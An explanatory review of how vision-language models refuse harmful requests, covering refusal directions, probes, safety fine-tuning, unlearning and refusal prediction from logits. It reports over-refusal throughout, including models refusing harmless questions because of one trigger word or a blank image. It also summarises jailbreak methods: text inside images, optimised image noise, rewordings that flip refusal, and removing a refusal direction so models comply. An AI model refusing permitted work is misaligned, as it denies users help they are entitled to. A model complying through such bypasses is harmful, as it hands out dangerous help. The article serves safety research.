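# Refusing harmful instructions in vision-language models, and whether the models know internally when to refuse

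## How vision-language models work, refuse and are measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can send it a photograph of a rash or a road sign and ask a question about it. Developers build most VLMs on a text-only language model, called the backbone, which they train to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Even after this training, a VLM sometimes complies with a harmful request, particularly when an attacker has designed the input to make it comply (a jailbreak), and sometimes refuses a harmless one (over-refusal).

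Even when a VLM complies with a harmful request, its internal processing may differ from its processing of a harmless one. Since 2024, several research groups have looked for a signal of this difference in the values the model computes before its first word. A developer who could read that signal reliably could stop a harmful answer before it starts. Such signals are easy to find but hard to interpret, and the results depend much on which part of the model researchers examine.

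### From an image and a question to the first word

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the open model that much of this research still uses. LLaVA connects a vision encoder, CLIP, to a language model, Vicuna, through a small projection.

Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a dog and asks what colour the dog is. The software scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The projection then converts each vector to the length that the backbone uses for words. The original LLaVA did this with a single matrix multiplication, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output and $W$ is learned; LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network. The result is 576 "visual tokens". *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026)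 gives this count, and 256 for the newer InternVL3.5.

The model turns the words of the question into vectors too, by looking them up in a table. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the backbone as receiving one sequence, with the visual tokens before the text tokens. A chat model's software adds a few formatting tokens after the question to mark where the answer should start. The final token of the whole prompt occupies the last input position.

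The sequence then passes through the backbone's layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, and the layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the information that attention brings in from other tokens, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The newer Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026).

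Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the last input position is the only one in the prompt that can contain information from the entire image, the entire question and all the formatting tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in LLaVA and found that information about an object in the image reaches this position in the middle to late layers.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state at the last input position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. LLaVA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *The First to Know*). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, in the simplest case the one with the highest score. If that token is "Sorry", a refusal will probably follow. The software appends the token to the sequence and runs the model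 again for the next one.

The order of these steps makes early detection possible. The values the model computes at the last input position, in every layer, depend only on the prompt, so a program can read them before the model produces any text. Reading them takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway.

The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the same three parts, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), but it also feeds visual information from several encoder layers directly into several backbone layers. Its last input position plays the same role as in earlier models.

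### Why a VLM refuses, and what an image changes

A VLM's tendency to refuse comes mostly from its language-model backbone. Developers fine-tune language models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out that comparable data with images is harder to collect, so VLMs usually get little safety training of their own. Some developers do add refusal examples that combine images and text. LLaVA's developers first trained only the projection, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projection and the backbone together on 158,000 conversations about images. They aimed to teach the model to converse about images, and refusal was not part of that aim.

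That second stage can make the backbone less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B with LLaVA's method after removing the unsafe examples from the data. The share of harmful text requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the share for harmful requests with images was 96.2%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions also fell, from 68% to 19.6%. So the model refused less in general, which is a broader change than losing the ability to recognise harm.

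Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, presented the same content as an image and as a written caption, and asked each model to describe what was toxic in it. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the gun images. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they saw almost no loss on text, as the backbone alone scored 86.4% on those captions. They argue that the hidden states of an image do not match those of the equivalent text closely enough to trigger the refusal the backbone learned from text. The test is a little odd, since describing a picture of a knife or a cigarette is hardly dangerous, but the gap between images and captions is too large for that to explain.

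Adding an image does not always weaken refusal in current models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten recent VLMs and found that five refused more than 90% of openly harmful text requests whatever image came with them. Models refused less reliably when only the picture conveyed the harm. When a neutral question asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10% to 93% across models.

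Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white canvas to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely changed, and three open models showed no such effect. Experiments that compare prompts with and without an image therefore need a blank image as a control, or researchers may attribute to the image's content an effect caused by attaching any image.

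Attackers exploit images in several ways. Some write the harmful request inside the picture and type an innocuous message. Others pair an ordinary-looking question with a photograph or generated picture that makes the question harmful. Others use optimised image noise, a pattern of pixel changes that an algorithm has tuned until the model complies. Text jailbreaks written for language models, such as persuasive rewordings, also work on the VLMs built on those models.

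### Probes and the refusal direction

Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the numbers inside a frozen model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which began as a way of finding out what language models represent about grammar and meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces an influential early use of linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2017. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results up, and converts the sum into a probability:

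$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled requests through the VLM, saves one hidden state for each, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. Training the probe does not change the VLM. The same method works with logits in place of hidden states.

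The refusal direction needs no training at all. It is the average hidden state on refused requests minus the average on accepted ones, at one layer and one token position:

$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

In a toy model, each hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. Two refused requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two accepted requests give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The refusal direction is the first average minus the second, or (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the same direction at length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

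A new request with hidden state (4, 4) scores 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6. The refused average scores 7.8 and the accepted average 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3 and the new request falls just on the refused side. The direction can also be used for steering, which means changing hidden states while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the accepted request at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 7) and raises its score from 3.0 to 8.0.

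In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used such a vector to change whether models refused instructions. They tested 13 open text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, and kept the vector that worked best on separate validation data. Removing that direction from the hidden states made the models comply with most of the harmful instructions they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

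Later work only partly supports the "single direction" of the title. Wollschläger and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions were clearly different, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. One direction is therefore enough to make a model refuse, but it does not describe everything that happens inside a model when it refuses on its own.

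### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Researchers in this field often say that a model "knows" a request is harmful. They can mean that an outside classifier can decode harmfulness from the model's hidden states. They can also mean that the model uses that information, so changing the information would change its answer, or that the model would call the request harmful if asked.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. In a medical example from *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), trained probes and simple contrast vectors sorted three kinds of model error about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% correct, against roughly 35% for a random control). Their directions differed, so good classification does not establish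 which direction to use for steering the model.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in three text-only chat models. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last input position, after the formatting tokens. When a model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for harmless requests at the last input position. The earlier position seems to encode something like harmfulness, and the later one something like the decision to refuse.

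They then took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the models' answers towards "Yes". Steering along the refusal direction still produced "No", which is the correct answer but also how a refusal begins. A probe at the last input position may therefore detect whether the model is about to refuse, which would not reveal the harm in a successful jailbreak because the model is about to comply.

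### Four questions for any internal signal

Four questions settle how much a claimed refusal signal is worth.

1. **Can the signal be read?** A probe has to separate harmful from harmless requests that it did not see in training. With thousands of numbers per hidden state and a few hundred examples, a perfect fit to the training data means nothing.
2. **Does it say more than the raw input does?** If every harmful example is a picture of text and every harmless one a holiday photograph, a probe can succeed by detecting lettering. The fair comparison is a classifier that sees only the image and the words, without the VLM's later processing. Li and colleagues guard against this problem in another way: they keep only harmful requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered, so that the label follows behaviour as well as content.
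3. **Does it survive a change of data?** Attackers do not draw their requests from the training set. A difference in kind between the data a detector learned from and the data it meets is a distribution shift, and a detector that fails under one has probably learned the habits of a dataset.
4. **Does changing it change what the model does?** Here the researcher has to intervene. Li and colleagues replaced the value of one neuron at a time with its average on safe requests, measured how far the probability of a refusal word fell, and compared the drop with that from 300 control neurons.

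How many of these tests a signal must pass depends on its intended use. A developer who only wants an alarm needs the first three, since it hardly matters whether the model itself uses the signal. The claim that the model knows when to refuse, in the sense of acting on that information, also requires the fourth.

### Metrics and benchmarks

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful input above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose a detector gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

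A working detector also needs a threshold. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the detector misses or, if there is no detector, that the model complies with. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. In the same example, a threshold of 0.6 misses one harmful request in three and flags nothing harmless, while a threshold of 0.3 catches all three but flags one harmless request in two. Even a small false-positive rate matters because most requests are harmless. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them.

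Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable. Some researchers count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and others have a second model judge whether the answer is harmful. Arditi and colleagues used both, because phrase-matching cannot distinguish a harmful answer from an incoherent one.

Five test sets recur:

- **MM-SafetyBench** has 1,680 unsafe questions in 13 scenarios, each with a generated picture, an image of written text, and a combination of the two. It contains no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.
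- **FigStep** presents harmful instructions as text inside an image.
- **JailBreakV-28K** has about 28,000 image-and-text attacks, most of them text jailbreaks carried over from language models.
- **XSTest** measures over-refusal with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program).
- **MMMU** asks college-level questions about images and has nothing to do with safety; researchers use it to check that a defence has not made the model worse at ordinary work.

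## Training a model to refuse with image and text examples

Adapting a language model to images can weaken the refusals it learned from text. Developers can restore those refusals, and extend them to images, by training the vision-language model on further examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a written answer, and in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Machine unlearning instead damages the model's ability to answer harmful requests. Each method sharply reduces harmful answers on standard tests, but it is much less clear that any of them teaches a model to recognise harm.

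### Supervised fine-tuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, first tried to remove the cause of the weakened refusals by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B without the 247 training examples that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. The share of XSTest's unsafe questions that the model answered fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%, while the language model it was built on answered 9.5%. Because cleaning the data was not enough, they built VLGuard, a dataset of refusals.

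VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmful image, such as a hateful meme, comes with one instruction and an answer that explains what is wrong with the picture. Each harmless image comes with a safe instruction paired with an ordinary answer, and an unsafe instruction paired with a refusal. That makes about 3,000 examples. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers.

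The same harmless image appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, so that the model cannot learn to use the image alone to decide whether to refuse. However, it can still learn to rely only on the text.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the written answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that token after the ones before it. If the written answer begins with "Sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training therefore makes the apology more likely after inputs like this one. The formula doesn't refer to harm, so the model can lower the loss by using any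 feature of the input that predicts the apology.

Developers can add such examples to the VLM's original training data (mixed fine-tuning) or briefly train a finished VLM on them (post-hoc fine-tuning). Post-hoc fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The model answered 87.5% of VLGuard's unsafe instructions about harmless test images before this training and 0.9% afterwards. On FigStep, where the harmful instruction is text inside an image, the attack success rate fell from 90.4% to zero.

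The model needed the 5,000 ordinary examples to avoid refusing far too many harmless requests. When Zong and colleagues trained it on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 91.2%. With the ordinary examples, it answered 80.8%. Training on VLGuard alone made the model refuse too widely even though a third of VLGuard's examples are harmless requests that it should answer.

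The training data also had to include images. Training on a text-only safety dataset stopped LLaVA from complying with plain harmful text requests, but the FigStep attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

Zong and colleagues removed every privacy example from a smaller training set, and the model still refused all the privacy-violating images in the test set. This suggests that the model learned something general, perhaps a broad idea of harm. But the harmful examples in VLGuard may also resemble each other in some simpler way, since the same procedure produced the training and test questions.

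### Preference training

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training also shows the model a worse answer. Each example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a dataset of 100,788 such examples for VLMs. They collected images by searching the web for terms related to 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini models wrote three prompts for each image, twelve VLMs supplied the answers, and GPT-4V chose the better of two answers based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce bias towards whichever answer came first.

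The chosen answers in the training set are better only in comparison with the rejected ones. An automatic safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, against 42.2% of the rejected ones.

The simplest way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one example, the loss is:

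$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In a VLM, $x$ is the image and question together, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the gain $g(y)$ measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The loss is small when the preferred answer's gain is much larger than the rejected answer's. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move away from the reference model.

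Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. Before training, both gains are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal four times as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, the gains become log 4 and −log 2, which differ by log 8. The sigmoid of that difference is 8/9, so the loss drops to about 0.12. The formula also gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. This example now gets a weight of 1/9 in the next update, whereas one with the two gains reversed would get 8/9.

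The older alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes more steps. Researchers first train a reward model to predict which answers people or an AI judge would prefer. The VLM then generates answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

On Zhang and colleagues' own test of 265 harmful questions, both methods cut LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 44.2% to zero. With DPO, the rate barely changed after training on 100 examples (43.4%), but it fell to 26.0% with 1,000 and 0.4% with 10,000.

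The mix of answers also mattered, apparently because a model needs examples of bad answers to learn to avoid them. After DPO on about 10,000 pairs from only the three safest models, attacks that combined harmful text requests with a phrase pushing the model to comply succeeded 65.4% of the time. With pairs from all twelve models, the attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen and compared results with and without training the projection. Training it made little difference on text-only attacks. On MM-SafetyBench, it reduced the average attack success rate under DPO from 1.6% to 0.6%. They suggest that training the projection helps the model detect harmful content in images, which is reasonable, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for it.

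### When refusal depends on wording

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, tested whether models trained in these ways refuse because a request is harmful or because of its wording. They first counted words in the training questions, focusing on words that contribute almost nothing to a question's topic. In VLGuard, one such word appeared in more than 80% of the harmless questions, and another appeared only in harmful ones.

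In supervised fine-tuning, if a word always comes before a refusal in the training data, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever that word appears. This rule is much easier to learn than one about privacy or fraud, and it works almost as well on a test set with the same phrasing patterns. Chen and colleagues call such a link a spurious correlation because the word predicts the label but is unrelated to the reason for it.

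To test the idea, they took the LLaVA-1.5-7B models that Zong and colleagues had trained on VLGuard. They reworded harmful test questions to include a word common in the answered training examples, without changing the questions' meaning. They also added a word associated with refusal to harmless questions. The table gives the results on VLGuard's test questions, including those for the two unlearning methods they tried as a remedy.

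| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answered, original wording | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

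Chen and colleagues tried three rewordings of each harmful question and counted the attack as successful if the model answered any of them, so the figures look worse than they would with one rewording. With one rewording, the mixed model answered 24.7% of the harmful questions and still refused 70.1%, so it had learned more than a rule about one word. The measure of compliance is also loose, because the AI judge assessed whether an answer was relevant and detailed, not whether it was dangerous.

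The over-refusal result is harder to dismiss because it took only one rewording. The rewording raised the mixed model's refusals of harmless questions from one in 22 to more than nine in ten, though the questions were no more harmful than before. The untrained model's refusals did not change. The effect is probably so strong because the word tied to refusal never appeared in a harmless training example, so the model had no evidence against refusing whenever it saw that word.

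Several checks support this explanation. Paraphrases of the harmful questions without the critical word mostly failed to get the model to comply. When Chen and colleagues replaced the word with a blank token, the probability of refusal rose sharply for a harmful question and fell for a harmless one. Blurring the image, adding noise or changing its colours made almost no difference, so the cue was in the text. Adding a computer-optimised string of tokens, usually considered a more powerful attack, raised the mixed model's compliance to only 5.5%. However, Chen and colleagues optimised the string on a single example, so they did not test the attack at full strength.

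Preference training had the same problem. A LLaVA model trained with PPO on 30,000 SPA-VL examples answered about 12% of harmful questions in their original wording and nearly 30% after one rewording. Its refusal rate on harmless questions rose from about 39% to 79%. One word made the VLGuard model more likely to answer and the SPA-VL model more likely to refuse. The word meant the same thing both times, so the difference must come from the training.

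Even without rewording, the VLGuard models did badly on unfamiliar harmless questions. The mixed model refused 68.7% of those from SPA-VL, while LLaVA without safety training refused 14.7%. The mixed model refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless test questions, so that test did not reveal the problem.

### Unlearning harmful answers

Machine unlearning began as a way to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Chen and colleagues used it for safety because it doesn't require written refusals, so it doesn't train the model to associate particular words with an apology. They adapted two unlearning methods from language models.

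Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states. Each harmful example contains an image, a harmful question and a harmful answer to it. The loss is:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's hidden state for the example, taken in this study from layers 4 to 6. The vector $u$ is random, and $c$ sets its length. Training pushes the hidden states of harmful examples towards this vector, so that later layers receive no useful information. A second loss keeps the hidden states of harmless examples close to their original values, and a third is the ordinary supervised loss on harmless answers.

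Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

In Chen and colleagues' version, $x$ is a harmful question with its image. The loss falls as the model's probability for the example drops relative to the reference copy's. The loss includes no preferred answer that would train the model to refuse.

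Both methods were far more robust to rewording, as the table shows, and had little effect on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about images, fell from 78.5% to 77.0% with RMU and 77.3% with NPO. The RMU model refused 18.1% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, close to the untrained model's 14.7%.

But the RMU model rarely refuses. When it was asked harmful questions in their original wording, 94.0% of its responses were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals, while the mixed model refused 99.8% of these questions. The NPO model's responses were 46.4% irrelevant and 51.1% refusals. An irrelevant answer prevents harm, but the user can't tell from it that the model has declined and might think the model has malfunctioned. Irrelevant answers also complicate the over-refusal figures, which count only refusals, so a model that answered harmless questions with nonsense would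 get a perfect score. The accuracy tests would detect widespread nonsense, but they might miss nonsense limited to harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as "label-free", but only the answers need no labels. Someone still has to sort the examples into harmful and harmless, and the two sets have the same unequal word counts as before, which may be why rewording still had some effect. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing explicit safety labels with the implicit effects of training on threat-related images.

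### Training on the hidden state as well as the answer

A model can also refuse only superficially, by apologising and then giving the instructions anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DAVSP* (AAAI-26), attribute this to training that targets only the response. Such training can succeed by making a standard opening likely, regardless of what the model computes about the request. Researchers call the result shallow alignment.

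This defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It shrinks the user's image slightly and surrounds it with a border 30 pixels wide, whose colours are trained. Earlier defences slightly altered the image itself, which made it harder for the model to see. Every image gets the border and a written safety instruction, whether or not the request is harmful.

To train the border, they first compute a direction in the same way as the refusal direction, at the last input position, from 470 harmful VLGuard requests that the model refuses and 470 harmless ones. Each new request $x$ then gets a score $s(x)$ along this direction, and the loss depends on its label:

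$$L_{\text{proj}}(x) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \mu_+ - s(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ \max(0,\ s(x) - \mu_-) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

The two limits $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless requests that defined the direction. In the toy model of the previous section, those averages were 7.8 and 2.8, so a harmful request with a score of 5.6 would add 2.2 to the loss, and a harmless one with a score of 2.0 would add nothing. An earlier version without these limits pushed the two groups as far apart as possible and ruined the model's answers to harmless requests. The loss also includes a smaller term that rewards the right response.

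On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 43.0% of attacks without any defence and 44.2% with the written safety instruction alone. It resisted 67.0% with a border trained only on responses, and 84.2% when the training also included the hidden-state loss. Supervising the hidden state therefore added 17.2 percentage points on a kind of attack absent from the border's training data.

The benefit was much smaller for a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which resisted 96.8% of FigStep attacks with the written instruction alone and 99.2% with the border added. The combined defence also lowered LLaVA's score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, from 1,818 to 1,602. Most of that loss seems to come from the written instruction, which on its own lowered the score to 1,538.

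Zhang and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. Raising low scores along the direction increased LLaVA's resistance to FigStep from 43.0% to 70.4%, and lowering high scores reduced it to 38.6%. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but their evidence doesn't show that it represents harmfulness, as their name for it, the "harmfulness vector", implies. The model had refused all the harmful requests they used to build it, and they took the hidden state at the last input position, where Zhao and colleagues had found something closer to a decision to refuse. The border may therefore strengthen the model's tendency to refuse without improving its recognition of harm.

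### Reasoning about safety before answering

Since 2025, several groups have trained VLMs to write an assessment of the request before answering it. *MSR-Align* (2025) provides training examples whose reasoning refers to explicit safety policies, an idea that began with text models. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in which the model reflects on unsafe reasoning and corrects it.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced a dataset with 4,000 training examples for reasoning about several images together. Each test example has a neutral question and two pictures, and the harm comes from the relation between the pictures. For instance, a camera and a bedroom can together suggest secret filming. A model that had learned only which words go with refusal would not be able to recognize the harm in these examples.

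Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, reward the assessment itself. Their 3,000 training examples each have an image, an instruction and three labels from GPT-5: whether the image is safe, whether the text is safe, and whether the two are safe in combination. The model has to describe the image, write its own verdict on each of the three, and then answer or refuse. A simple program scores the result:

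$$R = F \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

$F$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if not. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the verdict on the combination is wrong. If that verdict is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two verdicts that is right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 only if the verdict on the combination is right and the model then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

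For example, a prompt might pair a harmless photograph with a harmful question. A model that judges the image and the combination correctly, misjudges the text and then refuses gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.875. If it refuses after calling the combination safe, it gets no reward, although supervised fine-tuning would have given the same refusal full credit. The model produces eight outputs for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

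The gain shows mainly in over-refusal. Rong and colleagues measured this with MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that an oversensitive model tends to refuse. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking refused 27.0% of them before extra training, 98.3% after supervised training on VLGuard, and 68.7% after training on Think-in-Safety, an earlier dataset of safety reasoning. After training with Rong and colleagues' rewards, it refused 24.3%, and its resistance to FigStep rose from 88.1% to 99.6%. Reasoning examples alone evidently do not prevent over-refusal. Rewarding correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe requests seems to matter more.

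A written verdict can still depend on a surface cue. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that refusals in safety-trained large reasoning models were tied to the prompt's format and to sensitive keywords. Training designed to break those links reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

### The same request with a different kind of answer

Many current VLMs can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on the image, which lets software click a button or a robot pick up an object. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two versions, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a location, to vary the form of the answer while keeping the harm constant.

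All five models tested refused less often when asked for a location than when asked to answer in words. For requests involving direct harm, they refused an average of 62.9% of requests for an answer in words and 19.4% of requests for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, but when requests would endanger people, robots or property, it refused 86.0% of those for an answer in words and 39.6% of those for a location. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 7.7% of the direct-harm requests for a location. If anything, these figures overstate the models' caution, because an empty answer or a box around something irrelevant also counted as a refusal.

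Shayegani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures of refusals. When the safety examples were only in words, the model refused more direct-harm requests in words (86.5%, up from 78.0%) but refused to give a location less often (1.8%, down from 9.7%). When the safety examples were only in the location format, refusals rose to 94.2% for locations and 95.6% in words, but the model also refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 15.3%. With both kinds of example, it refused 24.7% of the harmless requests and still refused 96.5% of the time for locations.

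The gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it is clearest in the results for VisionReasoner-7B, which writes its reasoning before it gives a location. When requests invited it to apply a stereotype to someone in a picture, its reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the time, but it still marked a target in more than 99% of cases, so describing the problem had almost no effect on its output.

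After VLGuard training, LLaVA had the opposite problem and refused harmless questions because of a single word. A model can therefore learn to refuse without learning to recognise harm, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that it knows when to refuse. Hidden states may provide better evidence, as long as a probe trained on them does not rely on the same words.

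## Predicting refusal from the first token's scores

In *The First to Know*, Zhao and colleagues asked whether VLMs implicitly know when they are producing inappropriate content. In their main experiment, they trained a small classifier to predict whether a model should refuse, using only its logits for the first token, the last scores it computes before producing a word. For LLaVA, the classifier missed 7% of harmful requests, while the model complied with 71%. But a classifier that used only the words of the requests, without LLaVA, did almost as well, so the result is not strong evidence that LLaVA knows internally when to refuse.

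### Using the scores of words the model does not choose

A reader usually can't tell from the first word of an answer, such as "The", whether the request was harmful. But to choose that word, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe, $\sigma(w \cdot \ell + b)$, on the vector $\ell$ of all these scores, or logits (32,000 for LLaVA), instead of on a hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each task.

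Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens. For a harmful request, the model gives "The" a score of 12, "Sorry" 9 and "1" 4. For a harmless request, the scores are 12, 3 and 4. Both answers begin with "The", so the first word doesn't distinguish them. A classifier with a weight of 1 on "Sorry", no weight on the other tokens and $b = -6$ gives the harmful request a probability of $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95, and the harmless one $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.05. The real classifier has a weight for every token, and the most useful tokens aren't necessarily words of refusal.

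Most of the useful information seems to be in the logits of unlikely tokens. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on probabilities instead of logits, it did much worse, but log-probabilities worked almost as well as logits. This is probably because the softmax function nearly erases the differences among unlikely tokens. A token whose logit is 10 below the highest gets less than 1/20,000 of the top token's probability. Taking the logarithm restores the differences, because a log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token.

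Logits can't contain anything that the final hidden state lacks, as the model computes them by multiplying that state by a fixed matrix, $\ell = Uh$. It follows that $w \cdot \ell = (U^\top w) \cdot h$, so a linear probe on the logits is equivalent to a linear probe on the last hidden state. The advantage is practical, since a developer can use logits without access to the model's internal layers. But many commercial interfaces show users only the 20 highest, according to Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) in *What do your logits know?*

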